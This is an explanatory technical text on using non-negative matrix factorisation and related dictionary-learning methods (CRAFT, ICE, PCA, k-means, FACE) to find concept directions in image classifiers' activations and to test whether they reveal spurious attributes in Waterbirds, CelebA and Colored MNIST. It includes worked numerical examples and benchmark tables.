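# Non-negative concept decomposition of neural activations and whether its directions track spurious attributes

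## Spurious attributes and directions in a network's activations

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Nearly all of today's classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images, but nobody specifies what the numbers produced by the intermediate layers should represent.

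Non-negative concept decomposition is a technique for describing a trained network's activations. It rewrites the output of one layer as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called concepts, which people try to name by looking at the images that show each pattern most strongly. People hope to use it to audit networks. If a network relies on something irrelevant, such as the background behind a bird, one of the patterns may correspond to it, and an auditor could then find it without knowing beforehand what to look for. Whether the patterns do correspond to such irrelevant properties has to be tested, which requires a model with a known fault and a way to express "background" in terms of the network's activations.

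### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital alone predicted the diagnosis fairly well. More test scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because only images without this correlation between token and disease can reveal it.

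*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) adopts a definition in which an attribute is a function that gives 1 for every image where a property is present and 0 for every image where it is absent. An attribute is intrinsic to a class if it defines membership, as shape does for a digit. It is spurious if it correlates with the class in the training data without defining it. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun et al., 2019) offers a useful check, which is that changing a spurious attribute should not change the correct label, just as a frog moved from a swamp to a desert is still a frog. The distinction depends on the task and on what people want from it, so the images alone don't determine it. For example, long hair is intrinsic to the class "long-haired" but spurious for the class "blond".

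### The three test datasets

To test whether a method recovers a spurious attribute, researchers need data in which they already know the attribute. Vitry and colleagues use three such datasets, each with a correlation of 0.95 between class and spurious attribute in the training data.

Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Bahng and colleagues assigned each of the ten digits its own colour. Their code paints the background of a training image in its digit's colour with probability ρ, and in one of the other nine colours otherwise. The colour determines the digit at ρ = 1 and carries no information about it at ρ = 0.1. Bahng and colleagues used values from 0.99 to 0.999, and their ordinary network scored 89.1% on randomly coloured test digits after training at 0.99 but 10.4% after training at 0.999. Vitry and colleagues, who adapted the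 code, used 0.95. Another common version, described in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021), colours the digit itself, so papers that report results on "Colored MNIST" do not always use the same images. The dataset is useful because an experimenter can change the colour in any image without changing anything else.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and placing them on pictures of water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The original photographs came with species labels and an exact outline of each bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on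 land. In the validation and test sets, half of each class appears on each kind of background. Some of the bird labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses Waterbirds as one of its three benchmarks and also reports results on a corrected version.

CelebA consists of real photographs, and the correlation between class and spurious attribute was already present in them. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, assembled about 200,000 pictures of some 10,000 celebrities, and a labelling company marked forty yes-or-no attributes on each. In the usual set-up, which goes back to Sagawa and colleagues, the class is blond or not blond and the spurious attribute is the label "Male". In the standard training split, 94% of blond people are women, but people who are not blond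 divide almost evenly between men and women. Vitry and colleagues therefore discard images until class and attribute correlate at 0.95. If that figure is to hold among people who are not blond as well, they must discard most of the women in that group, which makes their training set quite different from the standard one.

Two further features of CelebA could affect what a decomposition finds there. Liu and colleagues observed that the image regions important for "Male" spread over the whole face, whereas those for "bags under eyes" or "wearing necklace" are local. A Waterbirds background also occupies a definite part of the picture. CelebA's labels are also uneven in quality. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labeled the same 1,000 images and disagreed about blond hair in 101 of them and about "Male" in 23.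 The class label, blond hair, is therefore noisier than the spurious attribute, "Male", and some of a model's apparent errors probably reflect disagreement over who counts as blond.

### Worst-group accuracy

A model that relies on a shortcut can still have high average accuracy, because the shortcut works on most images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of class and spurious attribute. Waterbirds and CelebA each have four groups, and Colored MNIST, with ten digits and ten colours, has a hundred. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. The counts below are for the standard splits and come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

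| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Not-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Not-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

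On Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. It gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Real networks do better in the worst group, but still well below their average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard fifty-layer image network, in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

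Worst-group accuracy on CelebA is imprecise because the test set has only 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's score by more than half a percentage point. Low accuracy is also only indirect evidence of a shortcut, since a network may do badly on a group because it had few examples to learn from. Sagawa's networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in their worst group, but failed on new images from the rare groups.

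### Activations and directions

A layer's activation for an image is the vector of numbers the layer outputs, one per neuron. Many layers end in a ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Vitry and colleagues take their activations from the last ReLU layer before the classifier's output because a decomposition that only adds non-negative pieces needs activations with no negative entries.

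Cutting the network at that layer leaves two functions. The encoder g maps an image x to its activation a = g(x), a list of p non-negative numbers. The head h maps the activation to one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The classifier is f(x) = h(g(x)), so the image can influence the prediction only through a.

Networks distribute information over many neurons, so Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in their review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, call it overly simplistic to assume that each neuron represents one property. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that several neurons may respond to the same property, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers therefore usually look for a direction, which is a vector with one entry per neuron.

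Suppose a layer has three neurons, and changing the background from land to water behind the same bird adds roughly (2, 1, 0) to the activation. The water direction is then (2, 1, 0), or equivalently (4, 2, 0), since only the proportions matter. No neuron is dedicated to water, and the first may also respond to blue feathers. One can measure how much water an activation contains by taking its dot product with the direction, or by finding how much of the direction is needed to reconstruct the activation. Both methods assume that a visual property corresponds to a single direction. Some researchers instead represent concepts as clusters or curved regions of activation space, which is somewhat more complicated.

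### Directions from labelled examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a standard method for finding an attribute's direction from labelled examples. The method runs images with and without the attribute through the encoder, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's boundary in activation space is flat, and the concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to it that points towards the images with the attribute. Because this vector is based on labels, it can serve as a reference for comparing directions found without labels. It is an imperfect reference, because two sets of random images also yield a vector.

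Labels for the spurious attribute are usually missing. The number of labels needed is only part of the reason, since some of Kim and colleagues' experiments needed just 30 images per concept. The harder problem is that somebody must already suspect the attribute. Nobody labels X-rays for metal tokens, for example, before learning that the tokens matter. Labelling everything that might matter is hardly practical, and Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe the human effort of annotating every concept as enormous. Vitry and colleagues therefore assume that an auditor has a frozen model and an audit set of held-out images labelled only by class.

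Decomposing the activations needs no attribute labels, but a person still has to inspect the resulting directions and decide what they represent. Pahde and colleagues raise a more basic concern. A factorisation groups activations by their statistics, without guidance towards any particular property, so it is not guaranteed to produce a direction that represents the artefact an auditor cares about.

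### Encoded, separate, used

The claim that a network "has picked up the background" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

An attribute is encoded if someone can predict it from the activations, for example with the linear classifier just described. This criterion is easy to meet. Liu and colleagues trained a network only to tell people's identities apart, without any attribute labels, and found neurons whose response tracked gender. This is not very surprising, since gender helps to tell people apart, but it shows that a network can encode a property that nobody trained it to predict.

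With labels for an attribute, one can always compute a reference direction for it. An unlabelled decomposition restricted to a small number of directions may not include one that responds to the attribute and to little else. For example, the background of a bird photograph may be readable from the activations but spread over several directions, or it may share a direction with the shape of the bird. Pahde and colleagues give a medical example in which a skin-cancer classifier's representation of colour patterns that indicate a lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone.

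Whether the model uses the attribute depends on the head. Kim and colleagues measure use by how fast the score of class k changes as the activation a moves a tiny step along a direction v. This is the directional derivative ∇h_k(a) · v, where h_k is the head's score for class k. A positive value means that more of the attribute raises the score. If the head is linear with weights w for that class, the derivative is w · v for every image. For example, if w is (1, −2, 5) and v is the water direction (2, 1, 0) from above, the derivative is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The head's score for that class does not change along the water direction, even though the layer encodes water and water has a clean direction.

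The head cannot use an attribute that the encoder does not encode. It is much less clear whether an attribute that the head uses has its own direction, because the head can respond to a direction that blends water with waterbird. Vitry and colleagues start from the hypothesis that it does, meaning that if a model relies on a spurious attribute to predict a class, at least one of the concept directions for that class will align with the attribute.

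## How non-negative matrix factorisation splits activations into concepts

To test that hypothesis, Vitry and colleagues compute the concept directions with a procedure that Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization). The procedure takes a frozen network and a set of images and returns two matrices of non-negative numbers. One contains the concept directions, and the other records how much of each direction each image patch contains.

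### From images to a matrix of activations

The procedure handles one class at a time. For "waterbird", it collects the images that the model classifies as waterbirds, whatever their true labels. Fel and colleagues select by prediction because they want to explain the model rather than the people who labelled the data. They warn that keeping only correctly classified images can hide biases and failures. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background will classify some landbirds on water as waterbirds. Selecting by prediction keeps those images but drops the waterbirds on land that the network gets wrong.

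The procedure then crops smaller patches from each image and enlarges them to the network's input size. For example, a patch 64 pixels wide is enlarged 3.5 times for a network that takes images 224 pixels wide. Patches help because a whole Waterbirds picture always contains both a bird and a background, whereas a patch from one corner may show only waves. An earlier method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), cut images into irregular segments and filled the space around each one with a fixed value. Fel and colleagues object that the filling can introduce artefacts, and they prefer plain crops because developers now routinely train networks on cropped images. That argument is weaker for a network trained only on whole images, because an enlarged patch is an unusual input for it.

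The encoder g turns each patch into an activation. In a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, a layer outputs a grid with one number per channel at each position. Each channel is one learned filter's response across the grid. For a 224-pixel image, the last block of a ResNet-50 outputs a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 channels. CRAFT averages each channel over the grid (global average pooling), which leaves 2,048 numbers per patch and discards where in the patch a pattern appeared. Stacking these vectors gives the activation matrix A, with one row for each of the n patches and one column for each of the p channels. Fel and colleagues advise in their code repository starting with at least 500 images of a class.

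### The objective

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates A by the product of two smaller matrices, U and W:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F, subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

W has p rows and r columns, and each column w_k is one concept direction. U has n rows and r columns, and its entry u_ik is the coefficient of concept k in patch i. The user chooses the rank r, the number of concepts. The squared Frobenius norm ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all entries, so the objective adds up the squared errors of the approximation. The factor ½ only simplifies the derivatives. The constraints allow no negative entries in either matrix.

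For a single patch, the approximation is

a_i ≈ u_i1 w_1 + u_i2 w_2 + … + u_ir w_r.

Each activation is thus approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. The residual, A − UWᵀ, is the part that the sum does not reproduce.

The factorisation is informative only if the rank is small. With 1,000 patches, 2,048 channels and ten concepts, A contains about two million numbers, while U and W together contain 30,480. Lee and Seung (2001) argue in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that a few directions can approximate many data vectors well only if they capture structure the vectors share.

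### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the factorisation uses two directions, bird = (1, 0, 1) and water = (0, 1, 1). This water direction is unrelated to the one in the previous section. The first neuron responds only to birds, the second only to water, and the third to both. Three patches then decompose as follows.

| Patch | Activation | Bird coefficient | Water coefficient |
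|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Water only | (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| Bird in front of water | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 1 |

For the last patch, 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3). The residual is zero in all three rows, which would not happen with real activations. The factorisation returns the two columns without the names "bird" and "water".

### Why adding without subtracting tends to give parts

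Without the non-negativity constraints, different directions would fit the same patches perfectly. For example, we could use a blend of bird and water, (1, 1, 2), and the difference between them, (1, −1, 0). The water patch is then 1.5 × (1, 1, 2) − 1.5 × (1, −1, 0) = (0, 3, 3), and the same two directions also fit the other two patches perfectly. Neither direction corresponds to anything we could point to in a picture. NMF cannot use the difference because it has a negative entry. It also cannot combine the blend with the bird direction, because the water patch would be three times the blend minus three times the bird direction, which requires a negative coefficient.

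Lee and Seung applied NMF with 49 components to 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. The components resembled mouths, noses and other parts of faces, often in several versions. NMF produces parts because it can only add components, so none can cancel another. A component showing a whole face would add features that many other faces lack, whereas a component showing one kind of mouth can have a coefficient of zero wherever that mouth is absent. Many entries in both matrices were exactly zero.

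NMF gave similar results with text. Applied to the word counts of encyclopedia articles, it grouped related words. It rebuilt the article on the United States Constitution partly from one group containing "supreme" and "court" and another containing "president" and "congress". The text example is in some ways closer to using NMF on activations, because words, like pooled channels, have no position in a picture.

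Lee and Seung did not claim that non-negativity is enough by itself to find parts, and they did not expect the method to find them in every collection of images, such as one showing objects from very different viewpoints. The bird and water example also depends on having one patch with water and no bird. If every patch contained both, blended directions could fit just as well, and the decomposition might not recover the true attributes.

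### Finding the two matrices

Fel and colleagues note that finding the best U and W exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Software therefore improves one matrix at a time.

With W fixed, finding U is a non-negative least squares problem. For each patch, the solver finds the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the activation from the given directions. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is also global, and standard solvers find it reliably. Finding W with U fixed is the same kind of problem. Vitry and colleagues alternate between the two, and the error never rises because a solver can always leave a matrix unchanged.

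Lee and Seung proposed a simpler scheme that takes a small step on each matrix in turn and doesn't solve either problem completely. It multiplies every entry by a ratio. In the notation used here, the updates are

U ← U ∘ (AW) / (UWᵀW)

W ← W ∘ (AᵀU) / (WUᵀU)

where ∘ and / work entry by entry. Take the patch (2, 1, 3), keep the two correct directions fixed, and start with the coefficients (1, 1), which rebuild (1, 1, 2). The patch has dot products of 5 and 4 with the two directions, and the reconstruction has dot products of 3 and 3. The coefficients therefore become 5/3 and 4/3, and the squared error falls from 2 to 0.22. Another update gives about 1.79 and 1.23, which is closer again to the correct (2, 1). The entries cannot turn negative, because the update only ever multiplies non-negative numbers. For the same reason an entry that starts at zero stays at zero, so the starting values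 should be positive.

Both schemes can stop at a solution that is not the best one, because the objective is convex in U alone and in W alone, but not in both together. For example, suppose we approximate the number 1 by a product uw. Both u = 2, w = ½ and u = ½, w = 2 give zero error, but the point halfway between them gives 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56, and a convex function cannot rise between two minima. With larger matrices, the error can have several local minima of different heights, and an algorithm that only reduces the error usually ends at one near its starting point. Lee and Seung call it unrealistic to expect a global minimum and claim only a local one. Vitry and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim of reaching a stationary point, where no small permitted change reduces the error to first order.

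The result of the factorisation depends on its starting values. The Python library scikit-learn derives these from a randomised singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that allows negative numbers. Fel and colleagues pass scikit-learn's result to their own solver, which is based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). ADMM keeps two copies of each matrix, one that fits the activations regardless of sign and one without negative entries, and penalises differences between the copies until they agree. It also produces dual variables, which measure how strongly each non-negativity constraint affects the solution. Fel and colleagues need these variables for their heatmaps. They report little variation between runs but acknowledge that a unique solution is not guaranteed.

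### Coefficients for a new image

Once W is known, a new image needs only the easier half of the problem. If its activation is a, its coefficients are

u(a) = argmin over u ≥ 0 of ½‖a − uWᵀ‖².

In the example, an image with activation (1, 2, 3) gets a coefficient of 1 for bird and 2 for water, since 1 × (1, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 3).

The activation (3, 0, 1) doesn't fit the concepts as neatly. Ordinary least squares would give coefficients of about 2.33 for bird and −0.67 for water, while non-negative least squares gives 2 and 0. The constraint raises the squared error from 1.33 to 2, but the water coefficient is now exactly zero instead of negative, so one can sensibly ask whether a concept is present in an image at all.

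Some researchers score a concept in a new image by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, as in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024). This is faster than non-negative least squares, but it counts twice whatever the directions have in common. The bird-only patch (2, 0, 2) has a dot product of 4 with bird and 2 with water, because both directions include the third neuron. An auditor who relied on the dot product would conclude that the patch contains some water, whereas non-negative least squares correctly gives it none. The difference is small if the directions barely overlap, but they may well overlap more in a network that has learned to associate water with waterbirds.

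Fel and colleagues learned the directions from enlarged patches but also apply them to whole images. A wave is smaller in a whole image than in an enlarged patch and has other things around it. Its activation may therefore differ, and the least squares step cannot correct for that.

### Factorising positions or patches

Before CRAFT, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) applied NMF to a classifier's activations in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, ICE, runs whole images of one class through the network instead of patches, and treats the vector at each position of the final grid as a separate row of the matrix. An image on a 7-by-7 grid therefore gives 49 rows, while a patch in CRAFT gives one.

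Keeping the positions gives each one its own coefficients, so the coefficients of one concept form a coarse map of where it appears. Zhang and colleagues rescale this map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image, and highlight the areas above 0.5. To score the whole image, they average the coefficients over all positions.

ICE also shows how concepts add up to a prediction. In many networks, only global average pooling and one linear layer follow the final grid. If the linear layer has weights q and a constant b for some class, the class score is

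score = ū_1 (w_1 · q) + … + ū_r (w_r · q) + ē · q + b,

where ū_k is the average coefficient of concept k and ē is the average residual. The importance of a concept is w_k · q, the directional derivative for a linear head. With the weights (1, −2, 5) from the previous section, bird has importance 6 and water has importance 3. For the image (1, 2, 3), leaving out b, the score is 12, of which one unit of bird contributes 6 and two units of water contribute the other 6.

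An audit of the concepts will miss any part of the background's influence on the score that runs through the residual term. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how well the network still works when its head receives the reconstruction UWᵀ in place of the real activation. They count how often the predicted class stays the same and compute the relative change in the correct class's score. They tested ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and on CUB, the source of the bird photographs in Waterbirds. Fidelity improved as they raised the number of concepts per class from 5 to 50. With 30 or more, using the reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2–5%, although the model had to choose among only five candidate classes. That is a fairly small loss, but an average over all images is weak evidence about the rare groups in which a shortcut causes errors.

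ICE uses the same directions at every position, so it could treat grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts only if the network itself produces different channel patterns for them. Fel and colleagues nonetheless criticise ICE for finding concepts tied to a location. A more solid difference between ICE and CRAFT is how much of the surroundings each row contains. In a late layer, the vector at one position depends on a large part of the image, so the vector for a stretch of water may also carry traces of a nearby bird. CRAFT removes the bird before the network processes the patch. This should give purer examples of the background, but it also feeds the network unusual images.

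### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Networks tend to merge different properties of a class in their later layers. The final layer only has to separate the classes, so everything typical of, say, a parachute picture can end up in nearly the same direction. Factorising a late layer may then produce a concept whose patches seem to have nothing in common.

CRAFT's remedy, the "recursive" part of its name, is to factorise again at an earlier layer:

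1. Take the coefficients of the puzzling concept k in all patches and find their 90th percentile.
2. Keep only the patches above it, which are the 10% with the most of concept k.
3. Run these patches through the network up to an earlier layer and collect the activations there.
4. Apply NMF to the new activation matrix.

The resulting directions are sub-concepts. The earlier layer has its own neurons, so these vectors are in a different space from the late activation and cannot be subtracted from it. People can still look at a sub-concept's patches, and in tests with people the sub-concepts seemed somewhat more coherent than the concepts they came from.

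For a background shortcut, the recursion might split a late-layer concept that mixes seabirds with sea into a bird part and a sea part. This is not guaranteed, because the recursion starts from the patches where the mixed concept is strongest. If all of those patches show a bird on the sea, the earlier layer receives no separate examples of bird and sea. Vitry and colleagues do not use the recursion but mention it as a possible improvement.

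### How much a concept matters to the score

A concept can be easy for a person to recognise even if the model doesn't use it. CRAFT therefore estimates each concept's importance by varying its coefficient and measuring how much the class score changes.

For each concept k, the method draws a random number M_k between 0 and 1 and multiplies the coefficient by it. Zero removes the concept, and one leaves it intact. The altered coefficients give the activation (U ∘ M)Wᵀ, which goes into the head h and produces a score Y. After many draws, the method computes the total Sobol index of each concept, a quantity from sensitivity analysis:

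S_k = E[Var(Y | all M except M_k)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance in the score when only concept k varies and every other concept stays fixed. An index near zero means the concept hardly affects the score.

In the earlier image (1, 2, 3), bird and water each contribute 6 to the score, so Y = 6M₁ + 6M₂. Each concept accounts for half of the variance, so both indices are 0.5. For the image (2, 1, 3), bird contributes 12 and water 3, and the indices are about 0.94 and 0.06. The index exaggerates the difference between strong and weak concepts because variance depends on the square of a contribution. If concepts interact, the total indices sum to more than 1. For example, if the score were M₁M₂, each total index would be 4/7, because each concept would matter only when the other was present.

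Fel and colleagues prefer the Sobol index to the directional derivative that Kim and colleagues use, because neural network gradients are noisy and get noisier further from the output. They compared the two measures on 100,000 ImageNet images with five random seeds. When they removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the derivative ranking, and it also rose faster when they added concepts to an empty activation. Noise is less of a concern in a last layer with a linear head, where the derivative is constant. The main difference there is that the Sobol index also accounts for how much of the concept an image contains.

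The index measures variance, which has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a concept that raises the waterbird score from one that lowers it. It also uses only the reconstructed activation, so it leaves out anything in the residual. An auditor looking for shortcuts cannot tell from a high index alone whether a concept is spurious, because the model also uses legitimate concepts such as the shape of the bird.

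### Naming and locating a concept

People name a concept by looking at the patches with the highest coefficients for it. For the ImageNet class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues found concepts that they describe as the engine and the blade, and four that are not part of a chain saw: a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The names are their own interpretations, and they acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name and that naming invites confirmation bias. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses ICE to collect examples of concepts, and a human annotator checks every result and keeps only the meaningful ones.

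Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights. It still returned concepts, but they mostly grouped patches by colour. A colour concept by itself is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to rely on colour, including on Colored MNIST.

Heatmaps show which part of an image produces a coefficient. ICE obtains them directly from its grid, but CRAFT averages over the grid, so it has to trace each coefficient back to the pixels. This requires calculating how the coefficient changes when a pixel changes. By the chain rule, that change combines the effect of the pixel on the activation with the effect of the activation on the coefficient. Backpropagation supplies the first effect. The second is harder to calculate because a coefficient is the solution of an optimisation problem and has no simple formula.

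CRAFT uses implicit differentiation. The solution satisfies a known set of equations, the optimality conditions, and it must continue to satisfy them when the activation changes slightly, which determines how the coefficients have to move. In the bird and water example, as long as both coefficients are positive, the rule works out to

bird coefficient = (2a₁ − a₂ + a₃) / 3.

For (1, 2, 3) this gives 1, as before. Raising the second neuron, which responds only to water, lowers the bird coefficient, because more of the third neuron's activity is then attributed to water. If the constraint is holding a coefficient at zero, a small change in the activation leaves it there.

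With these derivatives, most standard heatmap methods work for a single concept just as they do for a class score. Methods that don't need gradients also work, for example by covering part of the image and recomputing the coefficients. In one example from Fel and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap showed which pixels influenced the prediction, but not what about them mattered. CRAFT traced the prediction mainly to two concepts, which Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants", and showed where each appeared in the image. They suggest that people in ski pants are common in pictures of snow shovels. If so, the model's reliance on ski pants is the kind of shortcut an auditor wants to find.

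### Patch size, rank and layer

The user has to make three choices, including the number of concepts and the patch size, and no formula determines any of them. Fel and colleagues use 25 concepts in all their experiments. The documentation for the *CRAFT* software from DEEL, the French research project behind the method, lists defaults of 20 concepts and 64-pixel patches. Vitry and colleagues use 10 concepts and 50-pixel patches for Waterbirds and CelebA, and 8 concepts and 6-pixel patches for Colored MNIST, whose images are 28 pixels wide.

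Patch size limits which concepts the factorisation can find. Small patches isolate colours and textures but cut larger objects into pieces. Large patches contain several things, which leaves fewer examples of a single concept. An attribute as spread out as "Male" on CelebA may not fit into any patch.

The rank, or number of concepts, determines how finely the method divides the activations. Water may share a direction with something else if the rank is too low, or split into open sea, coast and ripples if it is too high. Raising the rank never increases the lowest achievable error, because an extra direction can go unused, so the error alone is not enough to choose the rank. As Zhang and colleagues point out, NMF also finds a new set of directions whenever the rank changes. A water concept found with eight directions may therefore look different, or be absent, with ten.

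The choice of layer affects which concepts the factorisation finds and how reliably their importance can be measured. Earlier layers respond more to edges and textures, and later ones more to objects. Zhang and colleagues favour the last layer because the head is then linear, so the importance of each concept can be calculated exactly. DEEL strongly recommends splitting the network before any global average pooling. Vitry and colleagues use the last ReLU layer without CRAFT's recursion, so their decomposition has to separate the bird from the background at the layer where the two are most likely to have merged.

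## What changes with clustering, principal components, prediction-matched NMF and sparse autoencoders

NMF is one of several ways to write activations as combinations of a few directions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods for extracting concepts all solve the same problem:

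minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖²_F

Each row of U again contains one patch's coefficients, and each column of V is a concept direction. (V replaces W because some methods allow directions with negative entries.) Researchers call this dictionary learning, and V the dictionary. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V.

| Method | Coefficients (U) | Concept directions (V) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | A single 1 per patch, otherwise 0 | Unrestricted |
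| Principal component analysis | Unrestricted | At right angles to each other |
| NMF | Non-negative | Non-negative |
| Semi-NMF | Non-negative | Unrestricted |
| Convex NMF | Non-negative | Weighted averages of real activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Output of a trained encoder, mostly 0 | Unrestricted |

### k-means and ACE

ACE finds concepts by clustering. It cuts the images of a class into segments of several sizes, fills in the space around each segment, runs the results through the network and groups the activations with k-means. K-means assigns each activation to the nearest of r centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The centres are the concept directions, and ACE ranks them with Kim and colleagues' directional derivative.

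Clustering assigns each segment to exactly one concept, which is a serious restriction. The three patches from the previous section were bird only (2, 0, 2), water only (0, 3, 3), and bird in front of water (2, 1, 3). With two clusters, k-means groups the two bird patches together, with centre (2, 0.5, 2.5). Both patches then have the same coefficients, so we can't tell which one contains water. A third cluster would separate them, but "water" and "bird in front of water" would then be two unrelated concepts.

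K-means rebuilds every patch as the average of some real activations, so its reconstructions are never implausible, and they are non-negative if the activations are.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean activation and finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no set of r directions reconstructs the centred activations with a smaller squared error than the first r PCA directions.

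For the same three patches, the first principal direction is about (−0.58, 0.79, 0.21) and accounts for 93% of the variance. Moving along it adds water and removes bird. The coefficients are −1.58 for the bird, 2.15 for the water and −0.58 for the patch with both. This contrast might alert an auditor to the background, but it doesn't describe something present in one image and absent from another. PCA could not have returned the two original directions, because bird and water share the third neuron and are 60 degrees apart. Its reconstructions may also contain negative numbers, which a ReLU layer never outputs.

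Subtracting the mean creates a further problem for audits. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA may miss a dog's head when explaining the class "dog", because a head that appears in every picture contributes nothing to the variance. PCA could miss water in pictures of waterbirds for the same reason.

### The 2023 comparison

Fel and colleagues ran PCA, NMF and k-means on ten ImageNet classes, using the last layer of three networks. The figures below are for ResNet-50.

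| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients equal to zero | Change between data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The change between subsets was measured by extracting concepts from different sets of 1,000 images, pairing the most similar directions and comparing them. Lower values mean more similar directions. NMF came between the other two methods on all three measures, and the order was the same for EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2. NMF reconstructed activations almost as well as PCA, and its directions changed much less than PCA's.

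NMF's middle position follows from its constraints. Its non-negative coefficients let a patch contain several concepts, whereas k-means assigns each patch to only one. Requiring the columns of U to be orthogonal as well would turn NMF into a form of clustering. The dot product of two non-negative columns is zero only when every term is zero, so no two concepts could occur in the same patch.

Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF offered the best compromise and used it for the rest of their work. Some of them had developed CRAFT, so they were not neutral, but the numbers support their conclusion. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it includes no scores for sparse autoencoders. It also did not test whether the methods could recover a known attribute, and a method whose directions are stable on average can still fail to recover the one an auditor needs.

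### FACE: matching the network's predictions

All of these methods are fitted to reconstruct the activations without using the head, so a small reconstruction error can change the prediction a lot. With the earlier class weights (1, −2, 5), an error of (0.2, 0.1, 0) leaves the class score unchanged, since 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 0. The smaller error (0, 0, 0.1) changes the score by 0.5. If the class was tied with one other, that is enough to move its probability from 50% to 62%.

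Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE* (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), therefore add a penalty to the NMF objective:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F + λ · KL(p ‖ q), subject to U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Here p contains the class probabilities for the real activation and q those for the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p_c log(p_c / q_c) over all classes c, is zero if the two are equal and grows as they differ more. It is about 0.03 in the example of the tied classes. The user sets λ, the weight of the penalty. Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates no longer work with this objective, so Bhusal and colleagues take gradient steps and reset any negative entry to zero.

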